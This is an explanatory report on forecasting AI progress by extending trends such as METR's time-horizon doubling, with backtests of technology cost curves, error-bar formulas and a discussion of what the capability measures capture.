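# Forecasting artificial intelligence by extrapolating trends, and the limits of the method

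## What does it mean to forecast AI by extending a trend?

Trend extrapolation is a forecasting method in which someone tracks a quantity over several years, finds a regular pattern in its growth, and assumes the pattern will hold for some years more. People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) this way usually start with a measure of what AI systems can do, note that it has been doubling at a steady pace, and calculate when it would reach a level that matters if the doubling continued. The milestone is the event they want to date, such as the arrival of AI that can do all of a software engineer's work. The threshold value is the level of the measure that they take as the mark of that event.

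Many of these forecasts use the time horizon, a measure that Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes successfully about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A system with a two-hour horizon has roughly even odds of completing a software task that takes a person two hours, though the system itself typically works several times faster. The AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts, called this "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

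### The shapes that growth can take

Growth is exponential when equal stretches of time multiply a quantity by the same factor. The time it takes to double is the doubling time, T. If the quantity stands at x0 today, then after a time t it stands at

x(t) = x0·2^(t/T)

A doubling time of seven months multiplies the quantity by about 3.3 in a year, and one of 3.6 months multiplies it by about 10. To find out when the quantity reaches a threshold value, set x(t) equal to the threshold and solve for t:

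arrival time = T·log2(threshold/x0)

The logarithm counts how many doublings lie between here and there, and T converts that count into months or years.

Exponential growth is hard to judge by eye on an ordinary chart because the early values all lie flat along the bottom. On a logarithmic scale, each equal step up the axis multiplies the value by the same factor (1, 10, 100, 1,000), so exponential growth appears as a straight line. The steeper the line, the shorter the doubling time. "Extending the line" of such a compounding trend means continuing it straight past the latest data.

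Nothing doubles for ever. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* uses the total number of cases in an epidemic as an example: the count grows exponentially while nearly everyone is still open to infection, then slows as the disease runs out of people, then stops. The resulting S-shaped curve is a sigmoid. Its best-known form is the logistic curve,

x(t) = L / (1 + 2^(−(t−m)/T))

where L is the ceiling and T is now the doubling time of the early, nearly exponential part. At time m the curve passes its inflection point, where growth per unit of time is greatest and begins to fall. On a logistic curve this happens at exactly half the ceiling. A long stretch in which the measure rises little or not at all is a plateau.

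Growth can also be superexponential, meaning that the doubling time gets shorter and the line curves upward even on a logarithmic scale. If the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, six doublings take about 33 months instead of 42. If this continued forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into 70 months. No real quantity can grow that way, so such a curve can describe only part of a history.

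### Five steps and a worked example

A forecaster must first choose a measure of AI capability, and that choice can affect the forecast. In *General capability*, Gregory Lewis (2026) argues that AI capability has no true interval scale, meaning one on which a step of one unit always represents the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius always represents the same amount of warming. He notes that every available measure tracks something related to capability, so the shape of the curve may partly reflect the measure. The time horizon has this problem. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold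 gains. A doubling time fitted to the easier stretch could overstate the pace of later progress, but the systems have since passed that stretch and their doublings have not slowed.

The second step is to fit a curve. For an exponential trend, this means plotting the logarithm of each system's horizon against its release date and finding the straight line closest to the points. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its researchers compared exponential, linear and hyperbolic curves on systems from 2019 to early 2025 and found that the exponential fitted much better. They rejected the logistic curve because the data showed no sign of a slowdown, and without one, small changes in the data greatly change the fitted ceiling.

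The forecast depends a good deal on which years the trend is fitted to. The long-run doubling time is around seven months, but *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* (foxphilip), a guide for policymakers, notes that a faster trend seems to have begun in 2024, when developers started training models to reason through problems step by step. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the update puts the current doubling time at roughly 3.6 months and the horizon of the leading models at about 40 hours, or a human working week.

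Third, the forecaster picks a threshold value. One example is 2,000 hours, a working year of fifty 40-hour weeks. The case foxphilip gives for a year is that people might be able to divide even a very complex problem into pieces that each take a human a year or less. An AI system that could handle any such piece might then handle any task in the field.

The fourth step is to calculate when the horizon will reach 2,000 hours. That is 50 times the current 40 hours, so the horizon has to double 5.6 times, since log2(50) is 5.6. If each doubling takes seven months, the horizon will reach 2,000 hours in 3.3 years, in early 2030. If each takes 3.6 months, it will get there in 1.7 years, in the summer of 2028.

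The last step is to attach an uncertainty range, which requires checking how the inputs affect the forecast. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the variation between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. In the worked example, a factor of 2.3 equals 1.2 doublings, or about eight months at the slow rate and four at the fast one. Combining all the least favorable inputs gives an arrival time of 4.0 years, and combining all the most favorable gives 1.3, but this range only reflects the choice of inputs and has no probability attached.

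Forecasters who want a probability have to add judgment. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, started from a leading horizon of about five hours and a long-run pace of slightly under two doublings a year, which pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026), she raised her median to 24 hours because the recent pace might have been faster, with a 20th percentile of around 15 and an 80th of around 40. By November the leading models had reached about the top of that range. Her straight-line figure was too low almost entirely because the horizon doubled faster than the long-run pace.

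### Two premises

The dates in the example assume that the horizon will keep doubling at the stated pace until it reaches 2,000 hours, and that a system with a 2,000-hour horizon can do all of a software engineer's work. Either assumption could be false while the other is true. The horizon might reach 2,000 hours on schedule, but companies might still hire engineers for the parts of the job that the test tasks lack. Or the horizon might stop growing at 500 hours, and that might be enough for a system to do all of an engineer's work.

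The fact that growth must stop somewhere weakens the first premise less than one might expect. If the horizon follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 4,000 hours, it reaches the 2,000-hour threshold at its inflection point, only about one doubling time later than the pure exponential would. With a ceiling of 1,000 hours, it never reaches the threshold. A sceptic therefore needs a reason to put the ceiling near or below the threshold.

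Errors in the threshold value also do surprisingly little harm, provided the growth stays exponential. Multiplying the threshold by ten adds 3.3 doublings wherever one starts:

| Threshold value | Doublings from 40 hours | At 7 months each | At 3.6 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working month (167 hours) | 2.1 | 1.2 years | 0.6 years |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | 3.3 years | 1.7 years |
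| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 9.0 | 5.2 years | 2.7 years |

Raising the bar from one working year to ten pushes the date back by one to two years. The definition of "a year" also changes the date slightly. When the leading horizon was 12 hours, foxphilip extended the seven-month line to year-long tasks in 2031, a date that fits a year of 8,760 clock hours. With a 2,000-hour working year, the same line reaches year-long tasks in mid-2030.

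All of this assumes that some value on the axis corresponds to the milestone, which is the part of the second premise most open to doubt. METR itself lists reasons why a long horizon does not mean that AI can automate jobs. The human times come from people new to the task, who are more like new hires than engineers who know the project. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are also cleaner than ordinary work, with success criteria that a computer can check, whereas most jobs involve other people and results that can't be scored automatically.

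The argument for a year-long threshold has the same problem. Somebody has to divide the ten-year problem into year-long pieces and fit the results back together, and the test tasks mostly leave out such judgment-heavy work. The newer tasks that Faisal describes include designing evaluations that METR could use in its own research. METR's staff found none of the models' designs good enough, though METR estimated the leading models' time horizon at a working week in the same update. If the milestone requires an ability that the tasks don't test, we can't locate it at any multiple of 2,000 hours.

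### Reasoning from first principles

Another way to forecast AI starts from the task to be automated. Ege Erdil, a former researcher at the forecasting institute Epoch AI, distinguished the two approaches in *What AI can currently do is not the story* (March 2025). Some forecasters look at what AI can do and how fast that has changed, and extend that trend. Others ask how hard a task is in itself, considering what computing resources the human brain uses for it, how much training data exists, and how costly it is to tell a system whether it has done well.

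He objects that extrapolation focuses forecasters on tasks AI can already do. He reproduces a table of notable AI capabilities that the researcher Andrew Ng published in 2016. The table omits question answering, image generation, programming and mathematics, and nobody could have extended a trend line for abilities that could not yet be measured. He makes a similar point about robotics and remote office work. AI systems would have scored near the bottom of a good benchmark in these areas, and a straight line through such scores might put success decades or centuries away.

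Some of Erdil's examples have little to do with trend lines. He criticises at length the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise economic output by 0.7% in ten years. Acemoglu multiplied the share of tasks exposed to existing kinds of AI by the likely savings on them. That method holds the range of tasks fixed, while a time-horizon forecast predicts how it will change. Erdil's criticism applies to the time horizon for a different reason, which is that the measure leaves out parts of a job.

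For those, Erdil recommends treating the brain as proof that a task can be done with a certain amount of computation and data, then asking how long it might take to find an equally good algorithm. He spreads his uncertainty evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between the computation that AI developers have already spent and a generous upper bound drawn from evolution. A thousandfold increase in the computation spent by 2030 would cover about a fifth of that range. He halves the result to allow for model error and gets a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He thinks this is too low because developers can make up for worse algorithms with more computation. The thousandfold increase is itself a projection, so this first-principles forecast also depends on extrapolating a trend.

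Erdil grants that extrapolation is often the more reliable way to predict the rate of progress on tasks AI already does at some minimal level. Self-contained software tasks are of that sort, so the first premise of the worked example is about tasks where the method works best. The second premise is partly about tasks that AI does badly or not at all, and the slope of the line gives no information about those.

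### From Moore's chart to a general law

Both kinds of reasoning appear in the paper that made trend extrapolation famous in computing. Gordon Moore, then research director of the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, had data on the number of components per integrated circuit that minimized the cost of each component. He drew a line through five points from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. The number had roughly doubled each year. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) saw no reason why the doubling should not continue for at least ten years, though he called the longer-term rate "a bit more uncertain". A chip then held about 60 components, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley's foundation stone* (2015). Ten doublings multiply that by 1,024, which gives roughly the 65,000 that Moore projected for 1975.

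Moore also checked whether engineering limits would stop the trend. He calculated that 65,000 components would fit into about a quarter of a square inch with manufacturing tolerances already in use. He asked whether the heat could escape and whether the share of working chips could rise far enough, and found no fundamental obstacle to either. In 1975 he announced that the industry had met the projection, and in the same talk he cut the expected pace from a doubling every year to one every two years. Over a decade, that change reduces the expected growth from a factor of 1,024 to a factor of 32.

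The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil extended this observation about chips to technology in general and called the result the law of accelerating returns. In his essay of the same name (Kurzweil, 2001), he plotted the computing speed per $1,000 of 49 machines from across the twentieth century. The points curved upward on a logarithmic scale, which means the growth was superexponential. Speed per $1,000 doubled every three years before 1950, every two years by the mid-1960s, and every year by the time he wrote. The integrated circuit was, by his count, the fifth technology in the series, after mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors. He argued that each technology gives exponential growth until it exhausts its potential, and then another replaces it. He attributed this pattern to feedback, because engineers use each generation of tools to build the next.

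One answer to the objection that every exponential ends in a sigmoid is that a chain of sigmoids can keep climbing long after the first has flattened. But the climb continues only if a new sigmoid follows each one that flattens. According to Astral Codex Ten, airspeed records also passed through three or four generations of engine, then stuck at about 3,500 km/h when nobody had the economic or regulatory will to develop a better one.

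Kurzweil had also applied the method to AI. In 1999, as Erdil recounts, he combined an estimate of the brain's computing power with Moore's law and arrived at human-level AI in 2029. Erdil counts this as first-principles reasoning, but only the threshold came from the brain, and the date came from the trend. Under Kurzweil's general law, the overall rate of technical progress, meaning the pace at which one fundamental approach replaces another, was doubling about every decade. That pace is harder to plot than computing speed per dollar, which has a unit, because someone must first decide which inventions count.

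## How well have steady trends predicted other technologies?

Moore's ten-year projection came true, which is partly why people remember it. One success isn't enough to judge how far to trust other steady trends. Backtests are more informative. In a backtest, researchers fit a forecasting method to only the early part of a record, then score its forecasts against the later part. The main backtests of technology trends come from researchers around the complexity scientist J. Doyne Farmer, first at the Santa Fe Institute and later at Oxford. They mostly use unit production costs, because cost data exist for many technologies and allow comparisons between them.

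### Moore's law against Wright's law

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected inflation-adjusted yearly costs for 62 technologies ranging from transistors to beer. Each record covered 10 to 39 years. For successive dates in the past, they fitted six candidate laws to the data available by then and compared the forecasts with the costs that followed.

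One candidate was a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by the same percentage every year, at a rate that differs between technologies. Another was Wright's law, which ties cost to production instead of the calendar:

cost = B·Q^(−w)

Here Q is the number of units ever produced, and B and w are constants. Every doubling of Q cuts the cost by the same percentage. Theodore Wright proposed this law in 1936 after studying aircraft manufacture. According to *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016), he considered only how workers got better at building a fixed design. People have since applied the law to technologies whose designs keep changing.

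One variation made cost depend on annual output, on the theory that economies of scale lower it. Another combined Moore's and Wright's laws, and it fitted past data well but forecast so erratically that the team dropped it from the comparison. A good fit with erratic forecasts is the usual symptom of overfitting, where a flexible formula captures noise along with the trend.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. Beer and refined sugar were among the easiest to forecast. Using data up to 2009, the study projected that household solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two either way. For 2030, the expected error was a factor of five or more.

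The two leading laws nearly tied because production tends to grow exponentially. If output and cost each change by a steady percentage every year, cost also changes by a steady percentage per doubling of output, and nobody can tell the laws apart. For solar modules, for example, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimates that the natural logarithm of cumulative output rose by 0.318 a year and the logarithm of cost fell by 0.121. Dividing the second by the first gives an exponent of 0.38, the same value the paper reports from fitting Wright's law directly. Each doubling of cumulative output therefore cut the cost by about 23%.

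Lafond and colleagues backtested Wright's law and Moore's law on 51 technologies, giving Wright's law the true later production figures, which a real forecaster would not have. It still beat Moore's law only slightly, and when one law missed badly, the other usually missed in the same direction. The laws' forecasts would diverge if production sped up or slowed down sharply, because Wright's law would then predict a change in the pace of cost reduction and Moore's law would not. Nagy and colleagues had too few such cases to find out which law is right.

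### How far off to expect a trend line to be

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large an error a forecaster should expect. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year the log cost y changes by a steady amount μ, the drift, plus a random shock n:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

The shocks average zero and have variance σ². Without them, the model is Moore's law. Forecasters commonly fit a straight line through all the points, and so expect an unusually low cost to return to the line the next year. In a random walk, the cost has no tendency to return to a line, so the forecast starts from the latest value. Farmer and Lafond found that this gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods. That is also a reason to count the doublings in an AI forecast from the current 40-hour time horizon,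 even though it lies above the long-run line.

To forecast τ years ahead from m past yearly changes, average those changes to get an estimate of the drift, μ̂, and add τ·μ̂ to the latest value. The error is the true value minus the forecast:

error = τ(μ − μ̂) + [n(t+1) + … + n(t+τ)]

The bracket contains τ independent shocks. The variances of independent quantities add, so the future shocks contribute τσ². The other term comes from misjudging the slope. An average of m changes, each with variance σ², has variance σ²/m. Multiplying it by τ multiplies its variance by τ², which gives τ²σ²/m. Past shocks distort the slope and are independent of future ones, so the two contributions also add:

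variance of the error = σ²(τ + τ²/m)

With ten years of data and a ten-year horizon, future shocks and error in the estimated slope each contribute 10σ², or half the forecast variance. With the same data, the slope error accounts for a sixth of the variance in a two-year forecast and two thirds in a 20-year forecast. A longer record reduces the slope error but not the variance from future shocks.

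In practice the forecaster must also estimate σ from the same few points. Measured against that estimate, the expected squared error is larger by a factor of (m−1)/(m−3), which is 2 for five yearly changes and about 1.3 for ten. The shocks aren't quite independent either, since a bad year tends to spill over into the next. Farmer and Lafond let a fraction θ of each year's shock recur a year later, which changes the variance to

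σ²/(1+θ²) · [−2θ + (1 + 2(m−1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)]

Setting θ to zero gives the simple formula. They used θ = 0.63, which multiplies the variance in the ten-year example by about 1.8. For long records and long horizons, Lafond and colleagues approximate the variance by multiplying the simple formula by (1+θ)²/(1+θ²), which is about 1.9 when θ = 0.63.

The value θ = 0.63 deserves some suspicion because Farmer and Lafond chose it to make the predicted errors match the observed ones. When they averaged the correlations in the individual records, they got only 0.25, and statistical tests rejected that value because it made the predicted errors too small. So θ probably also reflects things the model leaves out, such as changes in the drift.

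"How Predictable Is Technological Progress?" backtested forecasts for 53 technologies. It made 6,391 forecasts, each using five yearly changes to predict up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with the horizon roughly as its formula predicted, though the version without correlated shocks underestimated squared errors by about half. Beyond about 11 years, technologies tended to improve slightly more slowly than forecast, but few records were long enough to test this well.

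The forecast for solar modules used 33 yearly changes in cost, with costs falling about 10% a year. It projected that costs would fall by a factor of 5.5 between 2013 and 2030, with a standard deviation equal to a factor of 2.8 in either direction. It gave a roughly 5% chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. The forecast is useful, but much less precise than a single trend line drawn on the chart would suggest.

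Technologies that improve faster are also more erratic, as a few of the 53 show:

| Technology | Average yearly change in cost | Typical yearly shock (one standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Milk (US) | −2% | factor of 1.02 |
| Solar modules | −10% | factor of 1.16 |
| Memory chips (DRAM) | −36% | factor of 1.46 |
| Transistors | −39% | factor of 1.27 |
| DNA sequencing | −57% | factor of 2.3 |

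Farmer and Lafond fitted a line to this relationship. In logarithms, the typical shock is about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. They knew of no reason to expect the relationship in advance, but they suggest that faster improvement may amplify fluctuations, or that investors may face a trade-off between risk and return.

### Solar power, air speed and clock speed

Solar power is the best-known case of experts expecting a trend to end sooner than it did. Astral Codex Ten reproduces a chart, compiled by A.E. Hoekstra, of successive solar forecasts from the *World Energy Outlook*, the yearly report of the International Energy Agency (IEA). In edition after edition, the IEA expected the amount of solar power added each year to level off, but it kept growing. In 2014 the IEA's high-renewables scenario had solar panels producing 16% of the world's electricity in 2050, up from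 an earlier 11%. Their share had already reached 6% in 2024 (1.9 of 31 petawatt-hours, or trillions of kilowatt-hours), according to figures in *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026).

Extrapolating the growth of solar energy was also inaccurate, but it predicted too much growth rather than too little. Solar energy had grown by 42.5% a year from 1983 to 2013, and Farmer and Lafond calculated that at this pace it would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. To be on course, it needed a share of 6% to 8% by 2024, but Wagenvoort's figures imply a little over 2% of the useful energy that people consumed that year. The two shares have different denominators, but that doesn't explain so wide a gap. Wagenvoort puts the current growth rate at roughly 30% a year. The IEA's forecasters were right that growth would slow, but they expected it to slow far more and far sooner than it did.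 Farmer and Lafond had warned that production seems more likely than cost to depart from an exponential trend, and that they had no good error estimate for production forecasts.

Forecasters still disagree widely about solar power. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) forecast that solar will generate about 85 petawatt-hours a year by 2050, with a 90% range of 18 to 290. They consider even the most aggressive official scenarios too pessimistic. Although their method allows for an eventual ceiling, the top of their range is still 16 times the bottom.

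Air speed records stopped rising when no new type of engine followed the ramjet. The record for a crewed jet, about 3,530 km/h, has stood since 1976. Faster flight was physically possible, since the rocket-powered X-15 had flown at twice that speed in 1967. Astral Codex Ten notes that an engineer could have worked out where ramjets would top out, and an economist could have seen that no country had enough reason to pay for the next kind of engine. Forecasters could not have inferred either fact from the slope of the earlier records.

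Computer chips are a more awkward case, because clock speeds stopped climbing while the number of transistors on a chip kept growing. In 1994 a fast desktop processor ran at about 100 megahertz. Ten years later Intel's fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 gigahertz, 38 times as fast. Another decade at that pace would have led to about 140 gigahertz in 2014, but the real figure was around 4. Until the mid-2000s, smaller transistors needed proportionally less voltage, so engineers could raise the speed without overheating the chip. Once voltages stopped falling as transistors shrank, faster clocks produced more heat than the chip could shed.

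Transistors still kept shrinking. Between that Pentium 4 and Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, the number of transistors per square millimetre rose almost ninetyfold, doubling about every 2.8 years. Chip makers used the extra transistors to put more processors on each chip, which greatly helped programs that can split up their work but did little for others. Someone who extended the density trend in 2004 would have been broadly right about density, but wrong to treat it as a forecast of how fast an ordinary program would run.

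A forecaster using Farmer and Lafond's formula for error bars would have considered the clock-speed stall unlikely but possible. If we assume the shock size typical of a technology improving at that pace, a forecast based on ten years of data would have missed by about two standard deviations ten years later. That puts the stall roughly at the edge of a 95% range. Farmer and Lafond think such breaks do happen, but are neither so large nor so common as to make forecasting useless.

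### From cost curves to AI

The datasets probably make trends look somewhat more dependable than they are. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had shown no statistically significant improvement over their full records. These included nuclear power, whose cost rose by about 14% a year in their data, and crude oil. A forecaster at the start of those records could not have known which technologies to drop. Farmer and Lafond also showed that randomly removing half of the remaining technologies barely changed the results, but this test can't detect a bias shared by the whole collection.

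Nagy and colleagues required at least ten unbroken years of cost and production figures for each technology. They did not select technologies for having improved, but people rarely keep such figures for products that don't sell. Wagenvoort began with 1,362 records of technology adoption and kept 120, all of which had reached at least 80% of their estimated final level. He acknowledges an inevitable bias toward technologies that succeeded.

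This bias matters less for AI than for an untried invention, because AI has already passed the stage at which most inventions disappear. But nuclear power had passed that stage too, and Farmer and Lafond point out that a forecast of nuclear output made in 1980 from production data alone would have been far more optimistic than one made when they were writing.

A more serious difference is what the trends measure. A cost trend needs a unit that stays the same, and a watt of solar capacity is still a watt. A forecaster can therefore place a milestone on the same scale as the trend, and everyone can agree on what reaching it means. Farmer and Lafond imagined a rival energy source that cost a third as much as solar in 2013 and never got cheaper. With solar costs falling 10% a year, solar matches the rival's cost after about 11 years, and the formula gives the probability that solar is cheaper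 by any given date.

There is no agreement about which time horizon corresponds to doing all of a software engineer's work. The cost datasets can't help settle this because they don't record when a technology first became able to do something new. For example, the cost of sequencing a genome fell by more than half each year, but nobody could have used that trend to predict when doctors would cure an inherited disease. The backtests can therefore help judge whether growth in AI will continue, but not whether a forecast uses the right threshold.

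Moore's and Wright's laws predict almost equally well, so even the first premise is not fully supported. AI systems have improved while developers were using exponentially more computation to train them. Extrapolating that improvement over time can't show what would happen if the growth in computation slowed, just as solar's past costs can't show what would happen if factories stopped expanding.

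INET Oxford, the institute where Farmer and Lafond work, is planning a research programme that may provide better direct evidence on how quickly AI tools spread and how their capabilities improve. Wagenvoort and colleagues studied adoption curves, and their forecasts were typically within a factor of two. Those curves are relevant to how many people will use AI, but they give little evidence about what it will be able to do.

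Until such work exists, the cost data can give a rough idea of how wide the error bars should be. A time horizon that doubles every seven months is growing faster than any of the 53 technologies improved. If the link between pace and volatility holds at that speed, a typical yearly shock would be about 1.3 doublings. That is plausible, since the leading horizon in late 2026 was slightly more than one doubling above what the long-run pace had implied at the start of the year.

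At the seven-month pace, the horizon would reach 2,000 hours in early 2030, 3.3 years from now. Based on seven yearly changes, the simple formula gives a standard deviation of about 1.7 years in the arrival date, and the version with correlated shocks gives about 2.2. With the larger figure, the range within one standard deviation of early 2030 runs from about the start of 2028 to the spring of 2032. This estimate applies a relationship found in slower technologies to AI, and a forecaster with a longer AI record should use the volatility of the horizon itself instead.

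## What do the AI trend lines actually measure?

Most trend forecasts of AI rely on one of two measures. METR's time horizon measures an AI system's ability in hours of human work. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Both use almost the same equation to convert test results into a position on a scale. The two scales get their units from different sources, and much of the criticism of each measure concerns its units.

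### From timed tasks to a doubling time

For the first version of the time horizon, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) put together 170 tasks. Of these, 66 are single steps that take a software developer 30 seconds or less, such as picking the shell script out of four files. Another 97 take between a minute and about 30 hours. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour one is to make a tool for testing financial trades run 30 times faster. The other seven are open-ended machine learning problems that take about eight hours each. A computer scores all the answers.

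Each task has to be one coherent piece of work. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do them at once.

METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks while being timed. It defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less affected by one very slow attempt than the ordinary mean. On the longer tasks, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. Leaving out the failures probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, since someone who gave up might have needed much more time. When ErnestScribbler accounted for the failures, time horizons rose by 28–47%.

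Next, an AI system tries each task several times, and METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success, p, to the length of the task, t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the term (t/h)^β is 1, so p is one half. Rearranging the formula gives the task length for any other success rate. For 80% it is

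t = h·(1/4)^(1/β)

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β of about 0.86. With that value, a system with a 50% horizon of ten hours has an 80% chance of completing a two-hour task and a 12% chance of completing a 100-hour one. Its chance of success reaches 99% only on tasks of about three minutes or less. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

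METR also publishes 80% horizons, which show a similar trend to its 50% horizons. In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, a note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa cautioned against treating this similarity as a second confirmation of the trend. A curve with two parameters can't fit the top and the bottom of the success rates separately, so a system that gets better at very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon.

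A 50% horizon mostly describes a mix of tasks the system can do and tasks it can't, rather than even odds on each task of that length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Fithian and his co-author Drew Nguyen found the same pattern across systems. When one system attempted the same task repeatedly, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Running a system again after a failure therefore often won't help.

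The last step is to fit a straight line to the leading systems' log horizons against their release dates. No earlier step uses the release dates, so the steady growth comes from the data, not from the method. Jonas Moss calls this good modelling in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), but also found that four differently shaped trends fit the data equally well.

### From seven months to 3.6

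In March 2025 the doubling time was seven months. With METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published that January, the collection grew to 228 tasks, and METR measured 14 models again. The new doubling time depended heavily on where the fit began:

| Models in the fit | Original tasks | January 2026 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

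The figure of "about four months" comes from the middle row. Over the full record, the new tasks didn't change the doubling time, partly because METR had to reuse its old estimates for models from before 2023. On the new tasks, starting the fit in 2024 instead of 2019 cuts the doubling time by more than half. Switching from the old tasks to the new ones cuts it by about a fifth in the later periods.

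METR thinks the new tasks had a slightly different spread of difficulty. With the new tasks, the measured time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and GPT-5's rose by 55%. Claude Opus 4.5's rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes, less than a month after AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) used the older figure as its example of a time horizon.

The November 2026 figure of 3.6 months is about 110 days, slower than the 89 days METR had already found for models since 2024. The sequence of seven, four and 3.6 months therefore mixes changes in the pace of AI with changes in the starting year and the tasks, so extending it as a trend would be a mistake. Recent models have improved faster than the long-run rate on both of the earlier task collections. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that these collections share 155 tasks, so their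 agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

The forecast depends a good deal on the choice of starting year. Going from a 40-hour horizon to a 2,000-hour one requires 5.6 doublings, which take 3.0 years at 196 days per doubling, 2.0 years at 131 days and 1.4 years at 89. Rounding 196 days to seven months, rather than to the closer figure of six and a half, adds about three months to the forecast.

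### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark is only useful for a while. Early models fail nearly all of it and later ones pass nearly all of it, and at either end it can't separate good models from better ones. Epoch AI gets around this with item response theory, a family of statistical methods from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. Ho and colleagues (2025) set out the approach in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. In a basic form, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

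score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability.

Suppose two benchmarks both have a = 1, and a model scores 73% on the easier one and 12% on the harder one. The formula puts the model's capability one unit above the first benchmark's difficulty and two units below the second's, so the benchmarks are three units apart. If a newer model then scores 50% on the harder benchmark, its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty, which is two units above the older model's capability. We can now compare the newer model with models that were tested only on the easier benchmark. With many models and many benchmarks, a computer looks for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the scores at once.

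METR uses the same formula, with log h in place of C and log t in place of D. But METR sets each task's difficulty beforehand, from how long it takes humans, while Epoch infers difficulty from the models' own scores. Nguyen and Fithian note that inferring difficulty lets Epoch combine many benchmarks but makes the index harder to interpret.

The predicted scores stay the same if we add 10 to every capability C and every difficulty D, or if we double every C and D and halve every a. The zero point and the size of a unit are therefore conventions, and a gain of ten points is meaningful only in comparison with the gaps between known models. A forecaster can extend the ECI's trend line as easily as METR's, but will find it harder to choose a threshold. With METR's time horizon, the forecaster can at least start with a first guess, such as a working year.

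### Too few long tasks

In early 2026 METR was running out of tasks hard enough to measure the best models. METR (2026) noted in its progress report for February that most of the tasks behind the original estimates had taken contractors eight hours or less. The January collection had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and used estimates for the rest. No task was longer than about 30 hours. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval that Cotra gives as 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR noted on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

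Normally, the tasks a system fails determine the shape of its success curve at long task lengths. When a system passes many of the longest tasks, that part of the curve is poorly constrained, and results on much shorter tasks help determine where the curve crosses 50%. Alexander Barry demonstrated this in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a sensitivity analysis he published for METR in March 2026. When he altered Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better than the real one. The model's real failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve, which moved the 50% crossing to a longer task length.

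Barry also tried several other reasonable changes to the analysis:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the newest models' 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| Use other plausible success curves | Up to 35% lower |
| Leave out tasks that are public | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, little change for most others |
| Cap all task lengths at eight hours | 10–15% lower |
| Correct for noise in the human times | 25–40% lower for Opus 4.6, but very uncertain |

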